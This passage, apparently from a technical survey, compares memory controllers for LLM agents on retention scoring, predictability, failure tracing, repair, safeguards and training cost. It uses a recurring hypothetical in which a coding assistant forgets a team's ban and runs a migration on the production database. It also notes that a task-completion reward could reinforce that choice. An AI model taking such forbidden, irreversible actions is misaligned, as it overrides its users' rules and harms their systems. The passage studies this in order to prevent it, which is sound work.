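Chen and Cheng (2026), in a paper also called *Learning What to Remember*, measured how much difference this makes. They give each record $m$ a value that is a weighted sum of seven factors:

$$V(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i f_i(m)$$

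The factors are emotional intensity, relevance to the goal, fit with the user's values, relevance to the user, usefulness for tasks, reliability and past use. A simple search sets their weights. It starts with equal weights, changes some at random and keeps the change if the store then retains more evidence.

Chen and Cheng tested on 479 LongMemEval questions, keeping 30% of the conversation turns, and didn't test on LoCoMo. Only four of the seven factors were active, because the others need a language model, a user profile or a record of past use. They scored relevance to the goal in two ways, by similarity to the future question and by similarity to the session's topic. An agent would know only the topic at the time. The table gives the share of evidence kept.

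| What ranks the records | Future question known | Future question unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors, learned weights | 99.3% | 77.0% |
| Four factors, equal weights | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Relevance to the user alone | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Recency | Not applicable | 36.8% |
| Relevance to the goal alone | 97.9% | 28.6% |
| Random choice | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Once the question is known, similarity to it is almost enough to find the evidence, but similarity to the session's topic does no better than chance. A score for discarding records is therefore hard to interpret unless the policy chose without seeing the question. Replacing the formula with a small neural network raised the result by only 0.3 points, which is within the noise.

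The learned weights, which a developer can read directly, are 0.64 for reliability, 0.55 for emotional intensity, 0.23 for relevance to the user and 0.00 for relevance to the goal. Reliability here mostly means that the user, not the model, said something. The weights therefore favour the production ban over the assistant's own guesses, but the user's routine remarks and both staging addresses get the same credit for reliability as the ban.

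Emotional intensity has the second-highest weight, yet on its own it kept only 20.1% of the evidence, worse than chance. Chen and Cheng explain that a weight measures what a factor adds to the others. In any weighted sum, the size of a weight also depends on how much its factor varies. Chen and Cheng expect a coding agent to need different weights.

Two other systems apply similar scores to agents that carry out tasks. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) ranks records by a weighted sum of 11 features, including whether the original attempt succeeded and whether the record helped later. In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) train a scorer of a few kilobytes to choose which parts of the working context to keep word for word. In one task where other methods dropped a necessary detail and got stuck in a loop, the agent using this scorer finished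 with 37% fewer calls than when it kept everything.

### Weighing value against uncertainty

A controller that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose effects are uncertain. MemCon uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives extra weight to actions it has rarely tried, so it prunes the store at least once in every situation that recurs often enough. An unhelpful search wastes some tokens, but pruning can permanently delete a record.

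Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, propose treating uncertainty in the opposite way. In their framework, called DAM, separate components suggest records to add or delete. Each suggestion has an estimated long-term value:

$$V_t \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} C_\tau\right]$$

$C_\tau$ is the benefit to the agent at a later step $\tau$, minus costs such as storage, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes distant benefits count for less. Each suggestion also has an uncertainty estimate, $\Sigma_t$. A final component weighs the two and can block a risky deletion. Retrieval needs no such check because it doesn't alter the store.

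One simple version would allow a deletion only if $V_t - 2\Sigma_t$ is positive, where $V_t$ is the value of the deletion and $\Sigma_t$ is the uncertainty. If deleting the old staging address has a value of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the result is 0.20, so the harness deletes the address. Deleting the production ban might have a value of only 0.05, because nobody has mentioned it for a week, and an uncertainty of 0.40. The result is then −0.75, so the harness keeps the ban.

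Sun and colleagues report no experiments and say they offer a framework instead of a new algorithm. They leave the hardest parts open, including credit assignment. Scoring every possible change at every step could be slow. Reliable uncertainty estimates are also difficult to get from language models. If the estimates are too low, the system deletes records it needs, and if they are too high, it never deletes anything.

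Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that long-term value matters. They built problems with six records and nine steps, small enough to compute the best policy exactly. When the records in demand changed partway through, a planner that made the best choice for each step alone fell 31.5% short of the optimum. OSL-MR fell 10.1% short and the hand-made score 11.3%. This supports planning ahead more than learning, since the hand-made score did nearly as well. The learned version also received the current phase of demand as an input, which an agent working with a real team wouldn't have.

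### What a small controller can't see or change

A more detailed description of the situation lets a controller make finer distinctions, but it then has less experience of each situation. Jiang and colleagues varied the level of detail on ALFWorld:

| Distinct situations | Tasks needed to settle | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 14 | 63.4% |
| 312 | 30 | 67.9% |
| 1,140 | 78 | 65.7% |
| 3,420 | Did not settle | 61.2% |

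On question-answering tasks, five of MemCon's eight features never changed, and MemCon distinguished only 11 situations on GAIA. With features suited to these tasks, such as the number of tool calls, it distinguished 88, and its score rose from 22.4% to 23.6%. For the coding assistant, a request to try a migration and a request to rename a variable could look identical unless a developer had defined features that separate them.

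These controllers also need a clear measure of whether each task succeeded, which a benchmark provides but a coding team may not. If the assistant runs the migration on production and it works, a reward based on finishing the task would reinforce the choice that ignored the ban. OSL-MR needs marked evidence instead. If no training question concerns a standing rule, the network would learn from its labels that such records are useless.

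The controller can't improve what the records contain, either. Jiang and colleagues added MemCon to five memory stores, which raised ALFWorld scores by 4.5 to 8.2 points. The choice of store mattered far more than the controller. With MemCon, a store of summaries reached only 37.3%, compared with 67.9% for G-Memory.

MemCon's plan templates can remove a necessary detail because they replace particular names with categories, such as "shelf 3" with "[shelf]". The same method could turn the record of a successful migration on staging into "run the migration on [server]". MemCon could learn when to reuse that plan, but it has no action to restore the word "staging".

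## How predictable each controller is and how its mistakes are traced

A controller is predictable if a developer can say beforehand which memory operation it will run in a given situation, and on which content. It is debuggable if the developer can trace a failure to the operation that caused it and correct that operation without breaking others. A controller can have one property without the other. MemCon, for example, revises its table after every task, so its next choice is hard to predict. But anyone with a saved copy of the table can recompute the scores behind a past choice and see why MemCon searched again instead of reusing a plan.

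### Predictable operations, surprising results

Top-k retrieval runs on every request, and the same query against the same store returns the same records. A developer can predict the operation perfectly and still be surprised by what it leaves out, even though the code runs as written. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured such omissions on 1,540 LoCoMo questions, with GPT-5-mini answering each from five records. With plain embedding search, the five records lacked the necessary information for 15.8% of the questions when the store held raw conversation and for 21.2% when it held extracted facts.

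In principle, the developer could predict each miss by scoring every record against the query, but a record's rank depends on the other records in the store. In the earlier worked example, the production ban ranked third, behind two routine messages, and each new message about migrations may push it further down. A test that returns the ban on day 1 is therefore weak evidence that the same query will return it on day 8.

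The great advantage of fixed retrieval for debugging is that the developer can repeat it. The same search on a saved copy of the day-8 store returns the same list, and raising $k$ from 2 to 3 adds the ban to it. A system such as Mem0 loses part of this advantage because a language model writes the records, even though the harness decides when. In Yang's test of thirteen configurations, Mem0 did better with its model switched off.

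### How often a model uses its memory

When the model controls its own memory, even whether it runs an operation is probabilistic. If a model reads its notes in a share $p$ of sessions, independently each time, it reads them in all of $n$ sessions with probability $p^n$. Sonnet 5 read its notes unprompted about nine times in ten on the database task, so it would read them in all of ten sessions with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and skip them at least once with probability of about 65%. Sonnet 4.6 read them less than half the time, so it would almost always skip them at least once in ten sessions.

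The sessions may not be independent. If the model skips its notes mainly on requests that look easy, perhaps including "Try out the new migration", a developer could learn which requests those are.

Models also vary in how they carry out an operation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents on 19 tasks, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the sequence of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The changes in arguments included the wording of search queries. An assistant that searches its memory for "migration" in one run and "staging server" in the next gets different records from the same store.

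Decisions can also differ on identical material. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged three times whether a sample of artificial data showed that stock returns were predictable. Some samples contained no effect, and others contained a weak real one.

| Model | All three runs agreed, no effect | All three runs agreed, weak effect | Chance that two runs disagree |
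|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

The 47% for Qwen3-32B follows from the other two figures, because when three yes-or-no answers don't all match, two of the three pairs differ. Two coin tosses disagree 50% of the time, so this smaller model was close to guessing. Each agreement percentage comes from only 20 samples, and judging data is a different skill from deciding whether to open a file. The results still give a rough idea of how much a borderline decision can vary.

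Turning down the randomness in language models doesn't make them fully predictable. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that their outputs vary from run to run even under settings that should make them deterministic.

Averages are much steadier than single decisions. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a whole benchmark of tool-using agents three times and found a standard deviation in success rate of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. A developer can therefore forecast quite accurately how many sessions in a thousand will go wrong, but not whether the day-8 session will be one of them.

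### What training does to predictability

Reinforcement learning makes successful choices more probable, so a trained policy may choose more consistently than a prompted model. AgeMem's published tool counts don't show whether it does, because an average of 1.64 saved records per question could come from an agent that saves the same records each time it gets a question or from one that saves different records.

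A change of task is a bigger worry. AgeMem's training helped on unfamiliar benchmarks, but by uneven amounts that nobody could have predicted, and a model trained to store answers to factual questions failed almost completely when it needed to keep labelled examples. A developer who has tested a policy on one kind of task can't easily tell whether the next request is the same kind.

A trained policy's individual choices are also hard to explain. If AgeMem deletes a record, it may have judged the record outdated, or it may have learned to delete out of habit because training rewarded any update or deletion. The log contains the same tool call in both cases. With a prompted model, the developer can reword an instruction and see whether the behaviour changes. The trained model's habit is encoded in billions of parameters, and the model's own explanation may not match the real cause.

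Small learned controllers are easier to inspect. A developer can read MemCon's estimates, counts and the features it used, and can recompute the choice by hand. However, when two different requests produce the same features, the table shows why MemCon treated them alike but not how they differed.

### Why memory errors stay hidden

An agent with a faulty memory usually produces a normal-looking answer rather than an error message. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October 2026 article on agent design, gives an example. An engineering lead mentions that a project called Atlas targets December 15, and the agent saves this as a lasting fact. The date later changes to November 18 in the program's official system. A week after the change, the agent still answers "December 15", in the lead's preferred format.

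A missing detail can be just as hard to notice. In a test case from *MemFail* (2026), a user says that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returns a vaguer record, that she writes "during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answers "Maybe", even though the store held enough information to answer no.

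Such errors are hard to find for three reasons. Outdated and incomplete records are still well-formed text. The fault can also occur many sessions before the wrong answer, and Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *MemTrace* that the execution records in between can grow to tens of megabytes. Finally, a log doesn't show an operation that never ran, so if the assistant doesn't save the ban on day 1, there is no faulty step to find.

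Some errors leave a technical trace that nobody checks. Many memory systems require the model to write its updates in a strict format, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models broke it. With Nemori, GPT-4o-mini did so in 17.9% of cases and Qwen2.5-3B in 30.4%. With SimpleMem, the rates were 1.2% and 4.8%. The paper calls this silent failure because the agent keeps chatting fluently while its store deteriorates. Both models are old and small. The counts also include malformed updates that a backup parser could still read, so the share of records actually lost must be lower.

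A bad record also misleads whoever investigates the resulting mistake. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember both text and pictures. In one case, the assistant had labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asked for photos of frangipani, the assistant retrieved that record, cited it and returned the wrong picture. The answer matched the cited record, so someone who checked only that record would have found nothing wrong.

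### One failure under each controller

If the assistant runs the new migration on the production database on day 8, the developer who investigates has to check whether the store holds the ban (the write stage), whether the ban reached the working context that day (the retrieve stage), and, if it did, how the model interpreted it (the use stage).

If the harness follows fixed rules, the first two checks take minutes. The harness saved every message, so the ban is in the store. The search log shows that the search returned two routine messages, and when the developer repeats it with a longer result list, the ban appears third. The failure is in retrieval, and the developer can reproduce it at will.

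If the model manages its own memory, the developer looks for the ban in the `/memories` folder. If it is missing, and the day-1 transcript shows the message about production followed by a `create` command that saved only the staging address, this is a write failure. Rerunning day 1 might still produce a file that contains the ban, so one good run after rewording the prompt doesn't show that the new wording helped. Testing the change properly takes many runs before and after it. If the file had contained the ban, the day-8 transcript would show whether the assistant opened the file.

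A trained policy leaves the same kind of transcript, so the developer can locate the failure about as quickly. The policy might have saved the ban on day 1 and deleted it on day 6, when somebody asked for a single migration on production. Memory-R1's manager made this sort of mistake before training. The developer can see the deletion and restore the record, but can only guess why the policy deleted it and whether it will do so again.

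For a small learned controller such as MemCon, the log records the features, nine scores and the chosen action. MemCon's mistake on day 8 began before the retrieve stage, when the template dropped the word "staging". It looks like a poor choice at the retrieve stage because MemCon reused the plan "run the migration on [server]".

In a use failure, the ban is in the context but the model runs the migration anyway, perhaps because the request mentioned testing on real data. This failure looks the same under every controller, and repairing the memory system won't help.

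### Where failures begin

Several groups have sorted real failures into these stages. Jiang, Liao and colleagues took 467 wrong answers from a system built on a 4-billion-parameter model and replaced the output of each stage in turn with a correct one. If the answer then came out right, they blamed that stage. This method traced 394 of the 467 errors to a stage.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an agent using Mem0 passed a test of knowing a user's preference but then failed to act on it. The researchers first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. If the model then succeeded, the memory search had caused the failure. If it still failed, they stated the preference directly, so the model only had to apply it.

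| Study | Failures counted | Before the model used the records | While the model used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Liao and colleagues | 394 wrong answers about conversations with images | 62% (retrieving 34%, writing 18%, updating 10%) | 38% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Wrong answers in nine combinations of storage and search | 61% to 91% | 9% to 39% |
| *Know It, Act on It* | 722 cases of a known preference that the agent didn't follow | Less than half | More than half |

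The studies disagree partly because they define the stages differently. Yuan and colleagues count both details the extractor dropped and details the search missed as retrieval failures, and they say they didn't measure details lost at writing separately. *Know It, Act on It* started from cases where the agent had already shown that it knew the preference, which excluded many memory failures from its count. In its largest group of errors, the model had the right conversation in its context but couldn't work out the preference from it. When users had stated their preferences openly, retrieval caused nearly half of the errors.

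Search quality matters too. On raw conversation, keyword search alone left 35.3% of Yuan and colleagues' questions without the necessary information. Adding embeddings and having GPT-5.2 rerank the results cut this to 11.4%, while failures to use a relevant record stayed at 5% to 6%. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents fill in the details of a tool call from memory, found the same pattern across memory systems. In stronger systems, a larger share of failures came from the model not using evidence it had retrieved, though missed retrieval was still the largest group.

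For the coding assistant, a developer should probably check retrieval first, without assuming that the search is to blame.

### Letting a model find the faulty operation

Deng and colleagues built a tool that records every memory operation with its inputs and outputs, and links them into a graph. A developer can then follow one fact from the original message through extraction, updates and search to the answer. They call an operation decisive if correcting its output, and assuming that everything after it goes well, would make the answer right. The operation to blame is the earliest decisive one:

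$$o^* = \underset{o \in \mathcal{D}}{\arg\min}\; t_o$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of decisive operations and $t_o$ is the time at which operation $o$ ran. If an update on day 5 overwrote a correct staging address with a wrong one, the update gets the blame, and the search that returned the wrong address on day 8 doesn't.

Five of the researchers examined 160 real failures by hand to find the faulty operations. They then asked GPT-5.4 to find the same operations, giving it the correct answer to each question. The table shows how often it succeeded.

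| Method | All four memory systems | Mem0 only |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 18.8% | 5.0% |
| Search the log by keyword | 46.3% | 55.0% |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 59.2% |

Even the best method missed more than half of the faults overall. The method that reads the whole log did worst on Mem0, whose faults often begin in extraction or updates, because the log was too long and the method dropped many early operations. The graph helped most on Mem0. Following it took about four minutes and 1.9 million tokens per failure. Deng and colleagues also ran a test that left out the system that keeps everything in context. In that test, GPT-5.4 found 58.3% of the faults when it was told how the memory system worked and pointed to the original messages.

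The method also revealed patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single case. Mem0's extractor tended to keep general facts about a user and drop the details. Some of its updates mistakenly gave a record a new date without changing its text, which could make an old staging address look current.

Deng and colleagues needed the correct answer, which a working agent doesn't have. *MemDoctor* describes a way for the model that built the memory to check itself without one. After answering, it lists up to four facts that the question requires and works backward:

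1. If the retrieved records contain all the facts, any error lies in the answer.
2. If a fact is missing, the model looks among the records that ranked just below the cut-off, down to 50th place. Finding it there means that retrieval failed.
3. Otherwise it looks in earlier versions of the records. A fact that an old version held and the current one doesn't was lost in an update.
4. If the fact is in no version, or every version has it wrong, the fault lies in the original writing.

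The harness accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence it cites is in the store, which stops the model from using invented evidence to conclude that there is a fault. With these checks and the matching repairs, a 4-billion-parameter model beat every 8-billion-parameter system that Jiang, Liao and colleagues tested on two benchmarks. For the coding assistant, the method is weak at the first step, because the model has to identify the ban as a fact that the task requires. If it did that, it would probably have searched for the ban already.

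They also measured how easily chance can mislead an investigation. They planted known errors in the memory and compared each run with a control run in which they only reordered the sentences of the same records. Restoring the missing fact corrected 209 of the 267 answers that had turned wrong. Another 55, about a fifth of the total, were chance changes or also appeared in the control run. A developer who makes one change and reruns the agent once could easily credit or blame the change for something that would have happened anyway.

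### The wrong landmark

Anthropic reported that a single false note trapped the agent in its Pokémon experiment, and 机器之心 retells the case in detail. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge. A player who steps off it lands back on the road that led there and can't climb up again.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, as its landmark. At some point it wrote down that the building was on the east side of Mt. Moon, when it is on the west. On leaving the building, Claude therefore concluded that it had already passed the mountain and marked it as done in its notes. A few steps later it went over the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude assumed it had reached its new position by walking too far west.

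The agent fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third, it wrote that it should stop instead of looping, but it received an automatic reply to continue. It retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, and the run ended before it reached Cerulean City on the other side.

Anthropic then ran its consolidation process on the folder with the false note. Claude compared the notes with the session transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and went on to Cerulean City.

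The correction depended on the transcript, because the false location and the entry that marked the mountain as done agreed with each other. A process that only tidied the notes would have had no basis for correcting either. This is good evidence that checking notes against the transcript can help an agent recover from an error. But it is one case, and Anthropic chose a folder that it knew contained an error, so it doesn't show how often consolidation catches mistakes or adds new ones.

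### Repairing a mistake

A developer who has found the fault can correct the record, the decision that produced it, or both. Correcting the record is usually quick whichever controller made the mistake. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores whose notes developers can read and edit directly, and someone who knew the game could have fixed the landmark in a few seconds. But a controller that wrote one bad record may write another, and the controllers differ most in how a developer can prevent that.

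| Controller | Repair | When it takes effect | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Edit the code, for instance raising $k$ from 2 to 3 | On the next request | Every search returns a third record |
| Model-driven control | Reword the prompt | In the next session | Potentially every memory decision |
| Small learned controller | Add a feature or change a starting value | After it relearns, about 30 tasks for MemCon on ALFWorld | Its choices in every situation that the new feature splits |
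| Trained memory policy | Add training tasks that penalise the mistake | After another training run and new tests | Possibly habits unrelated to the mistake |

Rewording a prompt is quick, but it can do damage, as the instruction to record only failures did. Deng and colleagues had a program rewrite Mem0's prompts after failures. When their tracing method, though imperfect, first identified the operation at fault so that the program changed only the prompts involved, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7% in three rounds. Without the tracing step, the score fell to 44.7%.

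Developers often work around a trained policy's mistake without changing its parameters. For example, they can make the harness refuse a deletion or add an instruction against it to every prompt. This is a sensible repair, but it means a fixed rule again controls the decision that the policy got wrong.

*MemDoctor* repairs the records. The model rewrites a badly written record from the original conversation and rebuilds a bad update from the earlier versions. Neither repair is possible if the system has discarded the text it relies on.

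### Safeguards for any controller

Microsoft proposes a design that limits what any one component can do alone. The agent only makes requests. An application layer, written as ordinary code, decides whether to allow them based on the organisation's policies, and a memory service carries out the approved ones.

| Operation | The agent | The application decides | The memory service | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
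| Remember | Proposes a fact | Whether the source, sensitivity and purpose allow storing it, and for how long | Merges and stores the record, and sets an expiry time | Reject or quarantine the fact, or keep it for this session only |
| Retrieve | Names what it needs to know | Whose records the agent may see | Filters first, then searches and ranks | Continue without, ask the user, or leave out records with no known source |
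| Revalidate | Signals that it needs the current value | How fresh the value must be | Checks the saved copy against the system that owns the fact | Show the saved value only if policy permits, with its source and time |
| Forget | Asks for removal | What to remove, under the retention rules | Deletes the record and its copies, and verifies this | Retry, leave a marker in place of the record, and escalate |

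Revalidation works for the Atlas date because the agent looks it up in the official system every time, while still remembering how the lead likes answers laid out. It also works for a staging address in a configuration file, but the ban has no official source to check unless the team creates one.

This design also makes failures easier to trace, because each operation passes through code that can record it. Microsoft's tracing format has separate entries for creating, searching, updating and deleting a memory. A useful entry would also include the message a record came from and, for a search, both the records returned and those that narrowly missed the cut-off. Without the near misses, the developer in the day-8 investigation couldn't tell from the log that the ban ranked third. The raw log is also needed, since both the Mt. Moon correction and *MemDoctor*'s rewriting step depended on the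 original session.

Reversible deletion protects against a controller that removes too much. Anthropic's memory stores save an unchangeable version of a note every time it changes, so a developer can see what the agent wrote and restore the store to an earlier point. If the assistant deletes the ban on day 6, the old version survives. But old versions also preserve anything a user has asked the company to erase. Microsoft warns that deleting a main record can leave embeddings, summaries and caches behind, and Gou lists the tracking of such derived copies as a main risk of forgetting. A system that keeps versions therefore also needs an irreversible deletion that removes every version and derived copy, and a person should probably trigger it.

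The harness can also protect particular records. With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer's application can refuse any command that edits or deletes `/memories/standing_rules.md`, and can load the file into every session. This suits the ban, which only the team should lift, but would be harmful for the staging address, which has to change on day 5. Someone must therefore choose which records to protect, and the list should be short because every protected line takes up context in every session.

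A person can also review changes before they take effect, which Anthropic offers as an option for consolidation. Reviewers can judge a proposed change only if they can see where it came from. For example, "The Pokémon Center is east of Mt. Moon" seems plausible to anyone without the transcript. Review also can't catch information that the agent never proposed saving, such as a ban that the assistant failed to save on day 1.

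A survey of 435 papers, quoted in Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026), found that researchers across the field have paid less attention to these measures than to storing and finding information. A team that can't wait for better evidence can also withhold the production database password from the assistant. If the assistant then forgets the ban on using it, the database refuses the connection and returns an error message that somebody will see.

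## What each controller costs to train and run

Withholding a password takes a team a few minutes. Building an assistant that remembers the ban by itself costs more, and the bill has four parts:

- Development is people's time, spent writing and testing rules, prompts, tools or a reward.
- Training is the computing that adjusts a model's parameters. Fixed rules and prompted models need none, and MemCon learns while it works.
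- Running is what each task costs afterwards in model calls, tokens and delay.
- Redoing is whatever the team must repeat when the model or the task changes.

### What AgeMem and Memory-R1 disclose

The papers on the two best-documented trained policies describe their hardware but give no price.

| | AgeMem | Memory-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 8 Nvidia RTX 4090s with 48 GB each | 4 Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each (8 for the 14B model) |
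| Training questions | From HotpotQA, which has about 90,000; number used not given | 152 |
| Attempts per task | 8 | Not given |
| Batch size | Not given | 128 |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Scores from a language model in the reward | 3 per attempt | None |
| Other model calls | A model writes the distracting messages | GPT-4o-mini builds the temporary stores |
| Hours and price | Not given | Not given |

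Yu and colleagues plot the training of Qwen3-4B over about 100 steps but don't say how long a step takes. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, four of them cost $240 a day, so a company could probably afford a single run even if it took several days.

A team usually needs more than one training run. The comparisons in the AgeMem paper required at least nine. Six were for the full method, a version with the task reward alone and a version without the context tools, each trained on two models. The other three were for older memory systems given the same training. A product team could skip some of these, but it would still have to try several rewards. Yan and colleagues train Memory-R1's manager and answer agent separately, so each base model needs two runs.

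Memory-R1's training data also costs more than its 152 questions suggest. GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary store for each turn of the training conversations, so the number of these calls depends on the length of the conversations. The reward takes little compute, because a program can check for an exact match. AgeMem uses a language model to produce three scores per attempt, or 24 for a task with eight attempts.

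### Why the training bill grows so fast

Yu and colleagues write the amount of experience behind one update as

$$|\mathcal{E}| = B \times K \times \bar{T}$$

where $B$ is the number of tasks in the batch, $K$ the number of attempts at each task and $\bar{T}$ the average number of steps in an attempt. Each step is a call to the model, so doubling either the attempts or the steps doubles the calls.

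If an AgeMem attempt takes 15 steps, with one model call per step, eight attempts at a task take 120 calls. With a hypothetical batch of 32 tasks, 100 training updates would take 384,000 calls. If each attempt instead covered the coding assistant's week of 350 turns, at one call per turn, the same training would take about 9 million calls.

The number of tokens can grow even faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads its context at every step. If each step adds $c$ tokens and nothing leaves the context, an attempt reads

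$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{c\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. At 500 tokens a step, that is 60,000 tokens for 15 steps and about 31 million for 350, so 23 times as many steps means about 500 times as much reading. Compaction limits this growth, and a server can save much of the work by reusing its earlier computation.

Running fewer attempts saves money but weakens the comparison that GRPO relies on, and a single attempt leaves nothing to compare. Shortening the attempts, as Memory-R1 does for its manager, also saves money but hides mistakes that cause harm only much later. Imitation avoids multiple attempts because it needs only one recorded example of each decision. It performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning in Memory-R1's tests, so a team with a limited budget should probably try it first.

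### What one step costs in use

Suppose the coding assistant has 20,000 tokens in its context when a request arrives. Top-k retrieval compares embeddings and adds five records of perhaps 50 tokens each, or 250 tokens. If the model does the search itself, it must first write a query, and then an extra model call has to process the whole context again along with the results, about 20,250 input tokens.

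The harness uses 250 tokens on every request, even when the user only says thank you, while the model can skip the search. On these figures, model-driven search uses fewer tokens only if the model searches on fewer than about one request in 80. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, the threshold rises to one in nine. Preloading the ban uses fewer tokens than either method, since a 15-token rule reread over 20 calls adds 300 tokens to a task.

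Kumar notes that when an agent makes memory calls during a turn, cost and delay vary. Kumar says this is why Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Letta make small updates during a task and leave heavier cleaning for idle time. The delay depends on the operation. In Yang's forgetting tests, adding a model call made each case take about 30 times as long.

Rule-based systems can also be expensive if the rule calls a model often. In the CL-Bench comparison, a full run with Mem0's extraction at every step cost over 25% more than one with the agent's own notepad.

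In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang and colleagues measured how long users wait for an answer and what it takes to build each store beforehand. The last column shows a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the answers on LoCoMo for the six systems they ranked.

| System | Delay per question (seconds) | Hours to build | Tokens to build (millions) | Answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 1.73 | None | None | |
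| Plain retrieval | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1.6 | |
| MemSkill | 0.31 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| SimpleMem | 1.06 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| A-MEM | 1.18 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| MemoryOS | 32.37 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Nemori | 1.13 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 0.60 |
| MAGMA | 1.46 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.67 |

The two fastest of the six ranked systems gave the worst answers, so taking some time to structure memory seems to help. But using more time and tokens doesn't reliably improve answers. MemoryOS used more tokens than MAGMA, took 22 times as long to respond and scored lower. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of twelve systems, the most structured ones also took orders of magnitude longer to build and query than simple stores, without a matching gain in accuracy.

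The table leaves out the work of maintaining the store after it is built. Jiang and colleagues warn that if updates arrive faster than the system can process them, the agent works from stale records. They suspect that A-MEM takes 15 hours to build its store because it compares records in pairs. A store of $n$ records has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so growing from 1,000 to 2,000 records raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about 2 million.

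Consolidation can have the same problem if it reviews the whole store each time. Zhou and colleagues found that local maintenance, which changes only the affected part, was more cost-efficient than reorganising everything. When the staging server moves, for example, the assistant should check the few records about staging and leave the rest for later.

### What a trained policy saves in use

Training doesn't remove the extra calls of model-driven control, because the trained model still calls memory tools. After training, AgeMem's Qwen2.5-7B made 4.92 memory tool calls per HotpotQA question, up from 4.33, and its Qwen3-4B made 8.67, up from 7.50. The model may request several tools in one step, so the number of model calls can be lower than the number of tool calls. Some of the increase comes from the reward terms for good memory handling. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the task reward alone made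 only 3.93 tool calls.

Yu and colleagues also compared AgeMem with a variant that was trained the same way to use its memory store but had no tools for shortening its context. In that variant, the harness, rather than the model, searched the store at each step and added the results to the context.

| Model | Average prompt, retrieval variant | Average prompt, AgeMem | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,186 tokens | 2,117 tokens | 3.1% |
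| Qwen3-4B | 2,310 tokens | 2,191 tokens | 5.1% |

These savings are too small to justify the training by themselves. Prompts of about 2,000 tokens leave little to cut, but longer tasks offer more room. Takase's *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) relays results for Memex(RL), another memory policy trained with reinforcement learning. Its peak context fell from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens, or 43%, while its success rate rose from 24.2% to 85.6%. The benchmark had been modified and penalised large contexts, which favours a policy trained to keep its context small. The total number of tokens also may not have fallen by the same share as the peak.

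### Engram's test of training on fixed notes

A stronger case for training comes from Engram, a company that sells it. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram, founded in 2025, as training models on each customer's own information. (The memory system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* has the same name.) Engram's *Learning in a world of notes*, published on November 4, 2026, reports the company's own test of whether reinforcement learning helps an agent use existing notes.

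Engram used three collections. The first was a synthetic law firm's emails, memos and spreadsheets, about 100 million tokens in total. The second was the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, with deliberately inconsistent identifiers and definitions. The third was a snapshot of Engram's own internal workspace.

A separate agent running Claude Sonnet and Haiku wrote all the notes. Engram then trained an open model to read them, using Qwen 3.8 27B for the law firm and the internal workspace and GLM-5.3-Flash for the warehouse. In Engram's example, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The agent answering the question learns from the notes that one document has replaced another, then opens the current one for the details.

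The training used GRPO with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. The reward was roughly

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

so a larger $\lambda$ produced a model that spent less on each question. The comparison model had the same notes and an optimised prompt but no training.

Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points and cost about 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. The trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes, and cost less per question than frontier models of similar accuracy. Engram calculates that the training pays for itself within days.

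After 23 million tokens of further edits to the notes, the model that Engram had trained once on the first version still did better than the untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies for using notes rather than memorised their contents, which is a reasonable reading if the kind of question stayed the same.

The comparison with frontier models is less surprising because the trained model had practised in the same workspace with the same notes, and the frontier models had not. Engram did keep the test questions out of training. This is the right comparison for a company whose staff ask similar questions of the same files every day, but it is weak evidence about an agent that moves between unfamiliar projects.

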